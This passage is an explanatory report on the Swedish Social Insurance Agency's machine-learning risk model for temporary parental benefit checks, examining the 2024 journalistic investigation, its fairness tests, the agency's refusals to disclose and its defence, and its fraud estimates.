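# Sweden's benefit fraud algorithm and the 2024 investigation of Försäkringskassan

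## The benefit, the risk model and how reporters obtained the data

For years, Försäkringskassan, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to check when they claimed pay for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the daily newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model had singled out women, people with a foreign background (born abroad, or born in Sweden to two parents born abroad), low earners and people without a university degree. The agency withdrew the model in the summer of 2025. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) then closed its inquiry without ruling on whether the model was legal (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

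### A benefit paid on the parent's word

Temporary parental benefit (*tillfällig föräldrapenning*, colloquially "vab") has existed since 1974. It covers a parent who takes time off work to look after a sick child, normally aged between eight months and twelve years, for up to 120 days per child a year. According to Försäkringskassan's *Bidragsbrott* (2025), a short report on benefit crime, the agency pays just under SEK 9 billion a year to about 900,000 parents, who together submit nearly 5 million applications.

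Most of those applications are approved on the parent's own statement. The parent declares on their honour that the details are correct, and neither the employer nor the preschool has to confirm them. A medical certificate is needed only from the eighth day of illness. In 2017, 61 percent of some 4 million decisions were fully automated, according to *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* by agency analysts Arnek and Lovén (2018).

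This makes the benefit quick, but also easy to get wrong or abuse. The agency's computers could check an application against its registers, but the registers did not show whether a parent had been off work on a given day or whether the child had been at preschool. Arnek and Lovén thought that asking the employer and the preschool was basically the only way to find out.

A 2006 study by a Swedish labour-market research institute suggested that almost 23 percent of the benefit money was paid out wrongly, and from July 2008 parents had to send in a certificate of absence signed by the preschool or school. The requirement drew heavy criticism, and the government dropped it at the end of 2012 on the understanding that the agency would compensate with better checks. The agency planned to check about 5 percent of all applications at random, close to 200,000 a year, and to develop "risk profiles",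 its name for rule sets or models that pick out cases for checking.

Random checks fell from 93,150 cases in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017, while targeted checks rose from zero to 18,525, including some follow-up checks on people the agency had already caught in an error. Arnek and Lovén acknowledged that the agency had never carried out random checks on the planned scale. By 2017, whether a parent was checked depended almost entirely on the risk profile.

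### From application to control investigation

A parent reports the absence on the first day and applies for the money once back at work. Ordinary automatic controls stop the application if, for example, a medical certificate is missing. A separate filter, the risk profile, gives the applicant a risk score, and a high enough score triggers an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

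The agency responded to a high score in stages, at least in the period the data come from. In 2017 the first step was a check by a unit of about fifteen caseworkers in the northern town of Skellefteå, who asked the employer and the childcare provider whether the absences matched the application. Until November 2016 the caseworkers did this after the agency had paid, and reviewed three months of the person's claims. From then on they checked one application at a time before payment, to prevent wrong payments rather than try to recover them later.

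If the caseworkers found no error, the agency took no further action. If they found one, the next step depended on how the agency had sorted applicants in advance. Those with a high risk of error and a certain amount of earlier claims went to a control investigation, the agency's inquiry into cases where it suspects intent or gross negligence. For the rest, the agency checked future applications for a time. Caseworkers had previously judged whether an error looked deliberate, but under the new routine nobody did so before the case reached the investigators.

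*How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, Lighthouse Reports' methodology, says that applicants with the highest scores were automatically sent to control investigations. Arnek and Lovén write that this happened only if a check first found an error. Their account is the closer source for 2017, though the routine may have changed since. On either account, besides flagging applicants, the score helped determine how seriously the agency treated an error once it found one.

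The agency sorted cases in advance partly because of limited staff. In 2015 the profile had produced more suspected crimes than the investigators could handle, and the agency had to cut back its checks in the spring of 2016. Deciding beforehand which cases would go further let it control the number coming in. A control investigation can end with the agency stopping or reducing the benefit, demanding money back or reporting the parent to the police. In 2017 the agency received 3,119 cases for such investigation under this benefit, nearly half of them from the risk profile.

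### Why a model needs a random sample beside it

In a report to the government on its use of artificial intelligence, Försäkringskassan (2025) wrote that it uses supervised machine learning "to a limited extent" to produce risk profiles. In supervised learning, developers give a program many past cases for which they already know the answer. Here the cases would most naturally be applications that caseworkers had checked, each marked as containing a mistake or not. The program looks for combinations of characteristics that separate the two groups and turns them into a formula. The formula gives each new application a score that roughly measures how closely the applicant resembles people who made mistakes before, but contains no information about whether the child was ill.

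The results of such a model are hard to judge from the cases it selects. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 parents, and 1,000 parents in each group make a mistake. A model picks 500 parents from the first group and 100 from the second, and in both groups 60 percent of those picked turn out to have made a mistake. The agency's files now show 300 mistakes in the first group and 60 in the second. Anyone reading only the files would conclude that the first group is five times as prone to error, even though both groups have the same error rate. If developers train the next version of the model on those files, they risk building the false difference into it.

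A random sample avoids this, because chance selects people without regard to group. It shows how often each group makes mistakes that a check can detect, and the model's choices can then be compared with those rates. When the agency cut its random checks, it kept a few for much the same reason, to estimate how common errors were and to adjust the profile later. Random checks also provide a baseline for judging the profile's results. In 2017 caseworkers found errors in 34 percent of the randomly chosen cases and among 64 percent of the people the profile had picked.

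The agency refused to tell Lighthouse Reports whether it trained the model on random cases. It also withheld the code and the input variables, which are the facts about an applicant that go into the score. Försäkringskassan wrote in *Bidragsbrott* that its profiles sort cases by the applicant's behaviour. Without the list of variables, nobody outside the agency can test this or tell whether apparently neutral behaviour, such as a pattern of part-time work, stands in for sex or income.

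The agency also refused to disclose how many people its models had flagged. It had been more open before, when Arnek and Lovén published yearly counts of the people it checked because of this profile: 993 in 2014, 3,738 in 2015, 793 for most of 2016 and 7,401 in 2017. The public has no total for the model's full period of use, and no figure for people who scored high but whom the agency had no time to check.

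Computer Weekly dates the model's introduction to 2013, as does a written question to the responsible minister, Riksdagen's *Försäkringskassans användning av AI*. Försäkringskassan developed and piloted a risk profile for this benefit in 2013 and 2014 and made it part of regular work during 2014. The agency also told the government that it had worked systematically with AI since 2019, but that date refers to the start of a broader programme to build up expertise and introduce AI across the agency. The 2013 date does not prove that the pilot already used machine learning, because "risk profile" can also mean a set of handwritten rules. Lighthouse Reports describes the 2017 version as a machine-learning model, and the agency described the profile it withdrew in 2025 the same way to IMY.

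### The warnings of 2016, 2018 and 2020

The Integrity Committee, an official Swedish inquiry into privacy, objected to the practice in 2016, well before any journalist asked about it. The committee described it as "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to personal integrity, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The second, much more specific warning came from the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF), the independent body that reviews the agency. For its 2018 report *Profilering som urvalsmetod för riktade kontroller* ("Profiling as a selection method for targeted checks"), ISF obtained data on the model's selections and tested them. According to Lighthouse Reports, ISF compared each group's share of the mistakes in a random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. If a group makes half of all mistakes but accounts for two thirds of those the model finds, the model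 is catching that group's mistakes at a higher rate than other people's. ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment".

The agency rejected this, replying that it was unclear whether ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The objection has some basis, since statisticians have proposed many definitions of fairness, some of which cannot all be met at once. But the agency's doubts about ISF's tests were a reason to try others and publish the results, and it later refused to release any fairness results of its own.

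The third warning came in 2020, when the agency's own data protection officer wrote a note questioning whether the system was legal. EU law requires public authorities to appoint such an officer to monitor how they handle personal data. Lighthouse Reports refers to a redacted version of the note, and its summary does not give the officer's legal grounds, so the note is more useful as evidence of what the agency knew than as a legal argument. The agency kept using a machine-learning profile for another five years. It had revised the profile more than once since the pilot and was planning further changes in 2018, so the version it withdrew may have differed considerably from the one ISF tested.

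### Three years of refusals

Lighthouse Reports sent the agency its first freedom-of-information request in October 2021, as part of a series on welfare algorithms across Europe, and the agency refused it. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens more requests and exchanged hundreds of emails with the agency, which rejected nearly every request, saying disclosure would help fraudsters. The reporters went to court twice. As a test, they asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency replied that the figures were confidential. In one email, a senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about one of the reporters, apparently forgetting that he was still copied in.

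Sweden has one of the oldest freedom-of-information laws in the world, but Lighthouse Reports, which had made similar requests in nine countries, ranked Försäkringskassan as by far the least open agency. In some countries, the reporters had received source code, technical documentation and even models they could run.

The reporters obtained the data from ISF, which had used them to test the model for its 2018 report and still held them. ISF released the dataset when the reporters asked for it, although Försäkringskassan had refused to give them the same file.

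### What the dataset contains

The file covers 6,129 people whose applications the agency checked in 2017 and records whether it found a mistake in each. The model selected 5,082 of these people, and the other 1,047 were selected at random. Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation incorrectly describes all of the more than 6,000 people as flagged by the algorithm, though the methodology describes the two groups correctly. The difference is important because the random cases are the only baseline for measuring the model's choices.

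The random part of the file looks complete when compared with the agency's published figures. Arnek and Lovén counted 1,046 people in the 2017 random checks, one fewer than in the file. But they counted 7,401 people whom the profile had picked that year, about 2,300 more than in the file, so the model-selected part looks incomplete. Lighthouse Reports does not explain the gap, which could have arisen if ISF received its extract before the year's checks were finished. Comparisons between groups would still be valid if the missing people resemble those in the file, but estimates of the total number of parents the model picked would be too low.

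The file does not separate deliberate cheating from accidental errors, so a parent recorded as making a mistake may only have entered the wrong hours. Since 2015, the agency's caseworkers had registered every error, however small. When the agency reviewed 1,013 of the random cases from 2017, it found that 269 would have led to a wrong payment, and in 40 of those the error was worth less than a full day's benefit.

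The reporters received ISF's data in effectively five versions, which break down the same people separately by sex, whether they were born abroad, foreign background, income and education. People appear under pseudonyms, and nothing links a person's records across versions. The reporters could therefore compare women with men, and people of foreign background with everyone else, but could not look at women of foreign background as a group.

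In France and the Netherlands, Lighthouse Reports had been able to examine how the models worked but never learned whether the people the models flagged had done anything wrong. In Sweden, it had data on the outcomes but did not have the model. Reporters could use the file to see whom the model picked and how often it was right about them, but not which facts about a parent raised the score.

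## Testing whether the model treated groups unequally

Lighthouse Reports used ISF's data to compare women with men, people of foreign background with people of Swedish background, people without a university degree with graduates, and people earning below the median income with those earning above it. It applied six definitions of fairness and found significant differences between groups under all of them. The differences are not all in the same direction, and those affecting women are harder for the agency to justify than those affecting the other three groups.

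### Selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the model picks for checking. The model was far from "demographic parity", which means equal selection rates across groups. It picked women at more than 1.5 times the rate of men, and people of foreign background at nearly 2.5 times the rate of people of Swedish background. It picked people without a degree at 3.31 times the rate of people with one, and people earning below the median at 2.97 times the rate of people earning above it.

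Calculating a selection rate requires the number of applicants in each group, which ISF's file does not contain. Lighthouse Reports estimated these numbers from the random sample. Men made up 43.94 percent of that sample and 977,730 people applied for the benefit in 2017, which gives 429,614 men and about 548,116 women. An error in the overall total would not change the ratios between the groups' rates, because the total appears in both rates and cancels out. The ratios depend on how each group's share of the flagged people compares with its share of the random sample.

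The ratios show that some groups were checked more often than others, but not whether the difference was justified. If people without a degree made 3.31 times as many mistakes as graduates, even a model that selected only parents who had made mistakes could produce the same ratio.

### False positives and precision

A group's false positive rate is the share of its applicants without mistakes whom the model still picks for a check. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to face a check. The ratio was 2.4 for people of foreign background, and over 3 for both people without a degree and people with below-median incomes.

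Precision is the share of the people picked by the model who had made a mistake. According to Lighthouse Reports, governments often favour this measure because it concerns how reliable the model's predictions are. Precision was 1.08 times as high for men as for women. In the other three comparisons, precision was higher for the group that the model picked more often. It was 1.20 times as high for people of foreign background as for people of Swedish background, 1.19 times as high for people without a degree, and 1.09 times as high for people on low incomes.

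Simple arithmetic connects these measures. The number of error-free people whom the model picks in a group is the number of applicants times the selection rate times (1 − precision). The number of error-free people in the group is the number of applicants times (1 − mistake rate). Dividing one by the other gives:

false positive rate = selection rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − mistake rate)

Comparing women and men shows how this works. Suppose the selection ratio was exactly 1.5 and the model's 5,082 picks were split accordingly. Arnek and Lovén give the other two inputs, an error rate of 34 percent in the random cases and 64 percent among the people the profile picked. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, so the example uses 34 percent for both. The results are approximate.

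| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 429,614 | 548,116 |
| Picked by the model | 1,740 | 3,340 |
| Selection rate | 0.41% | 0.61% |
| Picked, with a mistake | 1,170 | 2,080 |
| Picked, without a mistake | 570 | 1,260 |
| Precision | 67% | 62% |
| All applicants without a mistake | 284,000 | 362,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| All applicants with a mistake | 146,000 | 186,000 |
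| Share of those whom the model picked | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The false positive rate for women is 1.73 times the rate for men, in line with the published "more than 1.7". Unequal selection accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the model's lower precision for women accounts for the remaining factor of 1.15. The false positive test largely repeats the selection test, because so few people were flagged that the ratio mostly follows how often the model picked each group. It also shows that some of the extra checks fell on women who had made no mistakes.

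The absolute risk was small. In this example, the model picked about one in 290 error-free women and one in 500 error-free men during the year. The real risk was probably higher for both groups, because about 2,300 of the people the profile picked in 2017 seem to be missing from the file.

Lighthouse Reports also compared false negatives, the applicants with mistakes whom the model failed to pick. Men, people of Swedish background, graduates and higher earners were more likely to be missed. But a mistake rate of 34 percent implies about 332,000 applicants with mistakes, so the model would have missed almost 98 percent of them even if all 7,401 people in the agency's own count had been correct picks. In the worked example, the false negative rates are 99.2 percent for men and 98.9 percent for women. Both rates are so high that it would be misleading to say the model let men off, although women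 were overrepresented among the few people it caught.

### Equal burden

The test that Lighthouse Reports calls "equal burden" accounts for how often each group makes mistakes. A group's share of the people flagged should equal its share of the people with mistakes in the random sample. For example, a group that makes up 40 percent of the people with mistakes should make up 40 percent of the people flagged.

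Lighthouse Reports took the idea from researchers at the Technical University of Denmark. It matches a condition that *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) discusses for allocating scarce resources such as medical care. A group is disadvantaged in a hospital when the model picks too few of its members, whereas in fraud control the disadvantage comes from picking too many.

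All four groups received more than their share of checks by this standard. In the worked example, women are 56 percent of the applicants with mistakes but 66 percent of the people flagged.

ISF's 2018 test used a group's share of the mistakes that the model found, instead of its share of the people flagged. All four groups were overrepresented by this measure too. In the example, women account for 56 percent of all mistakes and 64 percent of those found, so the model finds women's mistakes about 1.4 times as often as men's. The test is therefore another form of the false negative comparison.

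### Why the evidence is strongest for women

The random sample showed no higher mistake rate for women than for men, yet the model picked women more often and was right about them less often. The agency therefore could not use the usual defence that the group picked more often makes more mistakes. It also could not say that it had to sacrifice one kind of fairness for another, because a model can satisfy all these definitions of fairness at once when two groups have the same mistake rate.

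The random sample included only about 460 men and 587 women, so the difference between their mistake rates has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. But even if the true rates were 37 percent for women and 31 percent for men, women would make mistakes 1.2 times as often as men, which is not enough to explain a selection ratio of 1.5.

Among the people ranked highest by the model, women had made mistakes less often than men. This counts against the explanation that women were selected sooner because the model predicted better for them. In a case study of depression risk, Petersen and colleagues found that people in groups for which a model predicts well tend to receive more extreme scores, and so are selected sooner. Women claim this benefit more than men do, so the agency may have a longer record of them from which to predict. But if better prediction were the reason, one would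 expect the women at the top of the ranking to have made mistakes at least as often as the men there.

A randomised experiment from 2006 also gives no support for picking more women. Its estimate of nearly 23 percent overuse led to the certificate requirement. Engström, Hesselius and Persson (2006) described the experiment in *Överutnyttjande i tillfällig föräldrapenning för vård av barn* ("Excess use of temporary parental benefit for the care of children"). Researchers and the agency sent letters to randomly chosen parents, warning that their claims would face closer checks. The researchers compared these parents' claims with those of parents who had received no letter. They took a fall in claims after the warning as a sign of overuse that parents had given up for fear of being caught. The agency also carried out the promised checks, and the researchers included the claims that failed them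 in the estimate.

Overuse made up an estimated 19 percent of the money paid to women and 28 percent of the money paid to men. Women claimed more, so the total amount of overuse was about equal for both sexes. There would therefore have been reason for a model aimed at the likelihood of overuse to pick men more often, but little reason for a model aimed at the money lost to favour either sex.

The experiment usefully complements the random sample because it does not rely on checks alone. Somewhat more than half of the estimated overuse came from parents' response to the letter, including overuse that an employer or preschool might never have revealed. If women were just better at hiding false claims, the letters should have exposed some of those claims. But the experiment took place eleven years before the checks in ISF's file, and it measured money obtained through overuse, most of which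 the researchers thought was deliberate. The file counts any error, including an honest one. The difference is in the same direction in both sources, but their percentages are not comparable.

### Where the measures conflict

The other three groups probably did make more mistakes than their counterparts, based on the published ratios and the formula for the false positive rate. For people of foreign background, higher precision alone would have made the false positive ratio much lower than the selection ratio of nearly 2.5. It was 2.4, which is possible only if a smaller share of this group than of everyone else was free of mistakes. If a quarter of applicants had a foreign background, the ratios fit mistake rates of about 47 percent for them and 30 percent for everyone else. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded ratios and a guess about the group's size.

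On those numbers, people of foreign background made about 1.6 times as many mistakes and faced nearly 2.5 times as many checks. The agency could cite its higher precision to argue that each check on this group was better founded, and a critic could answer that the group's mistakes did not justify so large a share of the checks. Both would be right, because the model picked only the roughly half a percent of applicants with the highest scores.

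An invented example shows how that can happen. In one group of 1,000 parents, 20 have a 70 percent risk of having made a mistake and the other 980 have a 35 percent risk. In another group of 1,000, 8 have a 70 percent risk and the other 992 have a 30 percent risk. If a model estimates every risk correctly and selects everyone at 70 percent, it will have the same precision in both groups. But it will select 2.5 times as many people from the first group, although that group makes only about 1.2 times as many mistakes overall.

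Petersen and colleagues conclude that their version of equal burden, which has to hold at every cut-off in a range, generally conflicts with predicting each person's risk as accurately as possible. Failing the test therefore does not prove that the scores were wrong. It raises the policy question of whether an agency should concentrate its checks on the groups where high risks are easiest to find, when doing so leaves almost all the mistakes in every other group unexamined.

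A similar conflict had come up in the United States in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used by American courts, was more likely to label Black defendants wrongly as future criminals than white ones. The company behind it, Northpointe, rejected ProPublica's way of measuring bias. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a proof that explains why such disputes persist. Suppose that a model's scores are calibrated, so that among people with a score of 60 percent, in any group, 60 percent have made a mistake. The average score in a group then equals its mistake rate, *b*. If error-free people in the group receive an average score of *x* and people with mistakes receive an average of *y*, it follows that:

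*b* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*

If the model treats error-free people the same in both groups, and also treats people with mistakes the same in both, then *x* must be the same in each group, and so must *y*. When the groups have different mistake rates, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means perfect prediction. Any real model therefore fails to meet at least one of the conditions.

This weakens the false positive figures as evidence of unequal treatment for the three groups with higher mistake rates. Under the estimates above for people with a foreign background, a model that met equal burden and had the same precision for everyone would still produce a false positive ratio of about 2.2, only slightly below the published 2.4. The stronger objection for this group is that its members were checked disproportionately often relative to their mistakes.

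The data also cannot show why people of foreign background fared as they did. The National Audit Office's report on ethnic discrimination in government decisions, *Etnisk diskriminering* (Riksrevisionen, 2026), lists ISF's 2018 study among several that found systematic differences between groups. It adds that such differences can have objective explanations, which researchers need to control for. Lighthouse Reports could not do so with unlinked records, so the disparity by background may partly reflect income or education. The disparity may also be much worse for some subgroups, such as women of foreign background on low pay.

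### How certain the figures are

To test whether chance could explain the differences, Lighthouse Reports used bootstrapping. A computer drew 10,000 new samples from the existing records, putting each record back after drawing it, so that some people appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. The reporters recalculated every difference between groups in each sample. The p-value was the share of samples in which the original difference was reversed. For instance, if women had the higher precision in 100 of the 10,000 samples, the p-value for men's higher precision would be 0.01.

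This deals with random variation but gives little information about the size of a difference. Petersen and colleagues recommend publishing a confidence interval for each group instead. For example, men's share of the random sample, 43.94 percent, has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That alone would allow a selection ratio for women anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7. The whole range shows a clear inequality, though its exact size is uncertain.

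Bootstrapping also cannot correct for how the agency collected the data. The agency drew cases at random, so parents who applied often were more likely to be in the sample. Because women claim more, they may make up a larger share of the sample than of applicants. If so, the selection ratio for women would be higher than the published one when counted per person.

Eight outside reviewers examined parts of the design, method and results: Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Cynthia Liem of Delft University of Technology, Meredith Broussard of New York University, Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University, Jiahao Chen of the company Responsible AI, David Nolan of Amnesty International, and Eike Petersen, lead author of the paper on risk scores. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code so others could repeat the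 calculations.

Without access to the model, neither the reviewers nor the reporters could trace the disparities to a particular input. All the figures come from 2017. The agency refused Lighthouse Reports' request for the same data for later years, which would have shown whether the disparities had grown or shrunk.

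## Weighing the agency's defence

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the reporters' figures or the design of their analysis, according to Lighthouse Reports. Anders Viseth, the agency's head of analytics, who oversaw the model, argued that the figures were not evidence of a problem.

### Whether a check is a disadvantage

Viseth told the reporters, "The selections we make, we do not consider them to be a disadvantage," according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. He reasoned that the model only chooses cases and a human investigator always makes the final decision. A spokesperson added that the system flags applications rather than people, and that a flag does not automatically lead to an investigation. Parents who are entitled to the benefit will receive it, whether or not their application is flagged.

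Some of the agency's defence fits the 2017 data. Caseworkers found no mistake for about 36 percent of the people the model picked, so they evidently did not just assume that its selections were right.

But the check itself can harm a parent who has done nothing wrong. The agency checked applications before paying, so a flagged parent had to wait for money that replaces wages already lost. The Svenska Dagbladet series includes parents who could not afford basic essentials, according to Lighthouse Reports. These are individual accounts, and the agency has published no figures on how long flagged parents waited. Still, a delay is hardest on people with little money, whom the model flagged disproportionately often.

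A control investigation goes much further than a call to the preschool. Investigators can look through a person's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours, according to Computer Weekly.

The distinction between flagging applications and flagging people is also less clear than it sounds, because one application can lead the agency to check the person's others. In *Bidragsbrott*, Försäkringskassan wrote that when its systems flag something unusual, it can examine the person's earlier applications for every benefit and payments going back a long time. Under the 2017 routine, one error could also lead to checks on a parent's future applications.

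Unequal selection also matters for parents who did make mistakes. Suppose two parents each claim one day too many and the model flags only one of them. Even a fair caseworker will refuse the flagged parent the extra day, while the other parent keeps the money. Human review cannot correct this difference, because no caseworker looks at the second application.

The protection that the human decision gives also depends on how well investigators do their work. ISF reviewed control investigations from 2024 and found serious weaknesses, which Försäkringskassan summarised in its reply of 9 February 2026, *Svar på ISF-rapport Kontrollutredningar vid misstänkta bidragsbrott*. Investigators had documented cases poorly and given inadequate reasons for decisions. They had taken too little account of people's privacy, for example when making unannounced home visits. ISF questioned whether some of their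 methods had legal support and whether some investigations were objective and impartial. It also found that the way the agency divided the work sometimes caused delays.

Försäkringskassan replied that it had already acted on several of these points in 2025. It had trained investigators in interviewing, and they now had to record why an unannounced visit was necessary and that the person had consented to it. The work on home visits focused on assistance benefit, which pays for personal assistants for disabled people, so it may have changed little for parents. The agency also said that for some benefits someone other than the investigator makes the decision, but it did not say whether temporary parental benefit was one of them.

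ISF's review covered control investigations in general, including those that began with a tip-off, so it cannot show what happened to the parents the model picked. But it weakens a defence that depends on investigators correcting the model's errors.

Försäkringskassan itself described another weakness in that defence in its May 2025 report to the government. It warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output and follow it uncritically, and said the risk grows as the system becomes less transparent. The risk is smaller in the first check, where an employer can state whether the parent was at work, than in a judgement about intent. Investigators had to decide whether people the agency had already classed as high-risk had made their errors deliberately. The agency has not published any test of whether the classification influenced them.

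### Accuracy compared with random selection

The agency told Lighthouse Reports that its models are more accurate than random selection, and the 2017 results support this. That year, 64 percent of the cases the model selected had a mistake, against 34 percent of the random cases. At those rates, 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find 640 mistakes and involve 360 parents who had made none. Finding 640 mistakes at random would take about 1,880 checks, 1,240 of them on parents without mistakes. Replacing the model with random checks would therefore mean either checking more parents who had made no mistakes or finding fewer mistakes.

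However, the average doesn't show how the checks were divided between groups. In the previous section's worked example, the model was right about 67 percent of the men it picked and 62 percent of the women. Both figures are far above 34 percent, so the model beat chance for both sexes but still picked women too often. To defend the disparity on accuracy grounds, the agency would have to show that a more even model would have found noticeably fewer mistakes.

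The same example can be used to estimate roughly how many more mistakes the agency would have missed by checking fewer women and more men. Women were 66 percent of the people picked but 56 percent of those with mistakes. Making the first share equal the second would have meant moving about 500 of the 5,082 checks from women to men. If the agency had chosen the additional men entirely at random, and the women they replaced had made mistakes as often as the other women picked, the number of mistakes found would have fallen from about 3,250 to 3,110, or by 4 percent. The drop would have been smaller if a model had ranked the additional men even slightly better than chance.

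Choosing people by sex to achieve this balance would raise its own legal questions. The agency could instead have looked for the inputs that produced the gap, removed them and measured the loss. For the other three groups, which probably did make more mistakes, checking more evenly might lead to a larger loss.

Försäkringskassan has published figures that could support checking some of these groups more. Among people suspected of benefit crime under this benefit, low economic standard was 2.5 times as common as among other applicants, being born abroad 2.1 times, and being born in Sweden to foreign-born parents 1.9 times. The agency did not explain how it came to suspect these people. If it found many of them through risk profiles, the figures partly reflect whom it chose to check. The same analysis found hardly any difference between the sexes, so it does not justify picking women more often.

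The agency also argued that risk-based checks are "a standard way of working" in banking, insurance and retail. They are common, but that doesn't show whether this model treated groups equally. A parent with a sick child also has only one agency to apply to, while a customer who dislikes a shop's checks can usually go elsewhere.

### The equal-treatment procedure

After ISF's 2018 report, the agency designed a procedure for testing whether its models treat groups equally. Lighthouse Reports obtained a document that describes it in three steps:

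1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model picks. The group fails if its share at least doubles or halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency does no further tests for that group.
2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the people picked with its share of the correct picks, meaning those who turn out to have made a mistake. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is another failure.
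3. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

A threshold is reasonable, because small differences arise by chance, and a lawyer may be able to weigh circumstances that a formula misses. But these thresholds are very wide. Men made up 43.94 percent of the random sample, so their share of the people picked could fall to just above 21.97 percent before they failed step 1. Women's share would then rise from 56 to 78 percent, which is less than a doubling and less than a 30-point change. The model could therefore pick about 3.5 women for every man without triggering a closer look. Adjusted for the larger number of female applicants, that ratio would make each woman about 2.8 times as likely as each man to face a check.

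When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only people with higher education failed step 1, because their share had halved. Every group passed step 2, so the agency would not have had to adjust the model. People with below-median incomes passed step 1 even though the model picked them 2.97 times as often as higher earners. For two groups of equal size, the step 1 limit is a ratio of exactly three.

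Lighthouse Reports criticised the generous limits in step 1 and three other features of the procedure. One is that a group which passes step 1 never reaches step 2. The agency could therefore pick women much more often than men without checking whether it was right about women as often as about men. The procedure would also miss a model that picked both sexes at equal rates but was far less accurate for one of them.

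Another flaw is that step 2 does not compare groups with each other. In the worked example, women are 66 percent of the people picked and 64 percent of the correct picks, a difference of two points. If the number of picks and the men's precision of 67 percent stayed the same, precision for women could fall to about 44 percent before the difference reached ten points. More than half of the women picked would then have made no mistake. The test is even weaker for small groups. A group that makes up 8 percent of the people picked would pass even if every one of those picks were wrong, because its share of the correct picks would be zero, a difference of eight points.

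The fourth flaw is that the agency tests one characteristic at a time, so it doesn't test combinations such as women of foreign background.

Step 1 uses the random sample only to measure the size of the groups, and neither test uses the sample's most informative figure, which is how often each group makes mistakes. That figure made women's overrepresentation so hard to justify, and the agency could have taken it from its own random checks.

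The agency confirmed in an interview that it uses the procedure, but would not tell Lighthouse Reports how often, what the results were or how many models had gone to the lawyers. When asked why it needed the procedure if an investigation is not a disadvantage, it said only that having one was "appropriate". Viseth's assurance that the agency follows discrimination law therefore relies on tests that the 2017 model would have passed and whose results outsiders cannot see.

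A later audit suggests that the problem extends beyond one model. The English summary of the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) covers Försäkringskassan and six other agencies. The auditors found that the agencies relied mostly on general measures, such as training in public-service values, and seldom based them on an analysis of the risks in their own work, though some had begun more systematic work. Uncertainty about what data protection rules allow had held back attempts to measure those risks. The summary does not assess Försäkringskassan's procedure separately. The audit office recommended that all seven agencies regularly examine the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions.

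### How the agency estimates fraud

The agency cites the scale of fraud to justify both the model and the secrecy around it. It estimates that parents wrongly receive about SEK 1.3 billion a year, about SEK 800 million of it through deliberate fraud. The figures come from a 2023 memo by Försäkringskassan's analysts, which has the same title as Arnek and Lovén's 2018 report.

The analysts started with 8,320 randomly checked applications from 2021. Employers and childcare providers contradicted 1,678 of them, or 20.2 percent, in ways that would have led to a wrong payment. These applications contained 2,313 wrong days, 13.17 percent of the 17,557 days claimed in the whole sample. Applying that share to the 9.25 million days the agency paid for in 2021, at an average of SEK 1,076 a day, gives SEK 1,312 million in wrong payments.

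This part of the estimate is fairly reliable because it extrapolates from a random sample. The analysts acknowledged that their margin of error, about SEK 50 million either way, was probably too narrow, since wrong days cluster within applications. They also thought they had missed some errors by self-employed parents, whose claims can't be checked with an employer.

The division into deliberate and accidental errors has much less support. The analysts classed an error as deliberate if the parent had wrongly claimed at least two days. Nobody established what the parent had intended. This rule would class one knowingly false day as an accidental error, and would class a claim as deliberate if the parent had entered the wrong week by mistake.

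The rule classed 414 of the 1,678 faulty applications, about a quarter, as deliberate. They accounted for 58 percent of the money, or SEK 755 million. Adding smaller types of error, such as false income details, brings the total to about SEK 780 million, which the agency rounds to SEK 800 million. Lighthouse Reports pointed out that a cutoff of four days would reduce the deliberate share of faulty applications to just over 6 percent. The amount of money would fall less steeply, because applications with many wrong days cost more. The table applies three cutoffs to the 2023 memo's figures. The amounts for one and four days are approximate because they assume the same average payment per day.

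| Wrong days needed to count as deliberate | Faulty applications | Share of faulty applications | Estimated deliberate fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 1,165 | 69% | SEK 1,180 million |
| Two or more (the agency's rule) | 414 | 25% | SEK 755 million |
| Four or more | 103 | 6% | SEK 330 million |

The same checks therefore support any figure from SEK 330 million to almost 1.2 billion, depending on a cutoff that the analysts did not justify. They considered it a strength that their assumption was explicit, unlike the one in an earlier agency estimate. Stating the assumption lets others recalculate the result, but doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

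When the reporters asked why the agency had chosen two days, it replied that an answer would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud". This is hard to follow, because the agency had already published the cutoff and the analysts applied it to random checks after the event. A parent who learned why the agency chose it would still not know which applications the model flags.

Försäkringskassan was still using the SEK 800 million figure in 2025, with a footnote that all such estimates are somewhat uncertain. By then the problem had probably shrunk. The share of randomly checked applications with an error fell from 25 percent in 2019 to 16 percent in 2024, and spending on the benefit fell from about SEK 10 billion in 2021 to 8.6 billion in 2024. The agency cautioned that the error rate covers both honest and deliberate errors. It also thought a publicity campaign about extra checks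 in autumn 2024 explained part of the latest drop.

### Police reports and convictions

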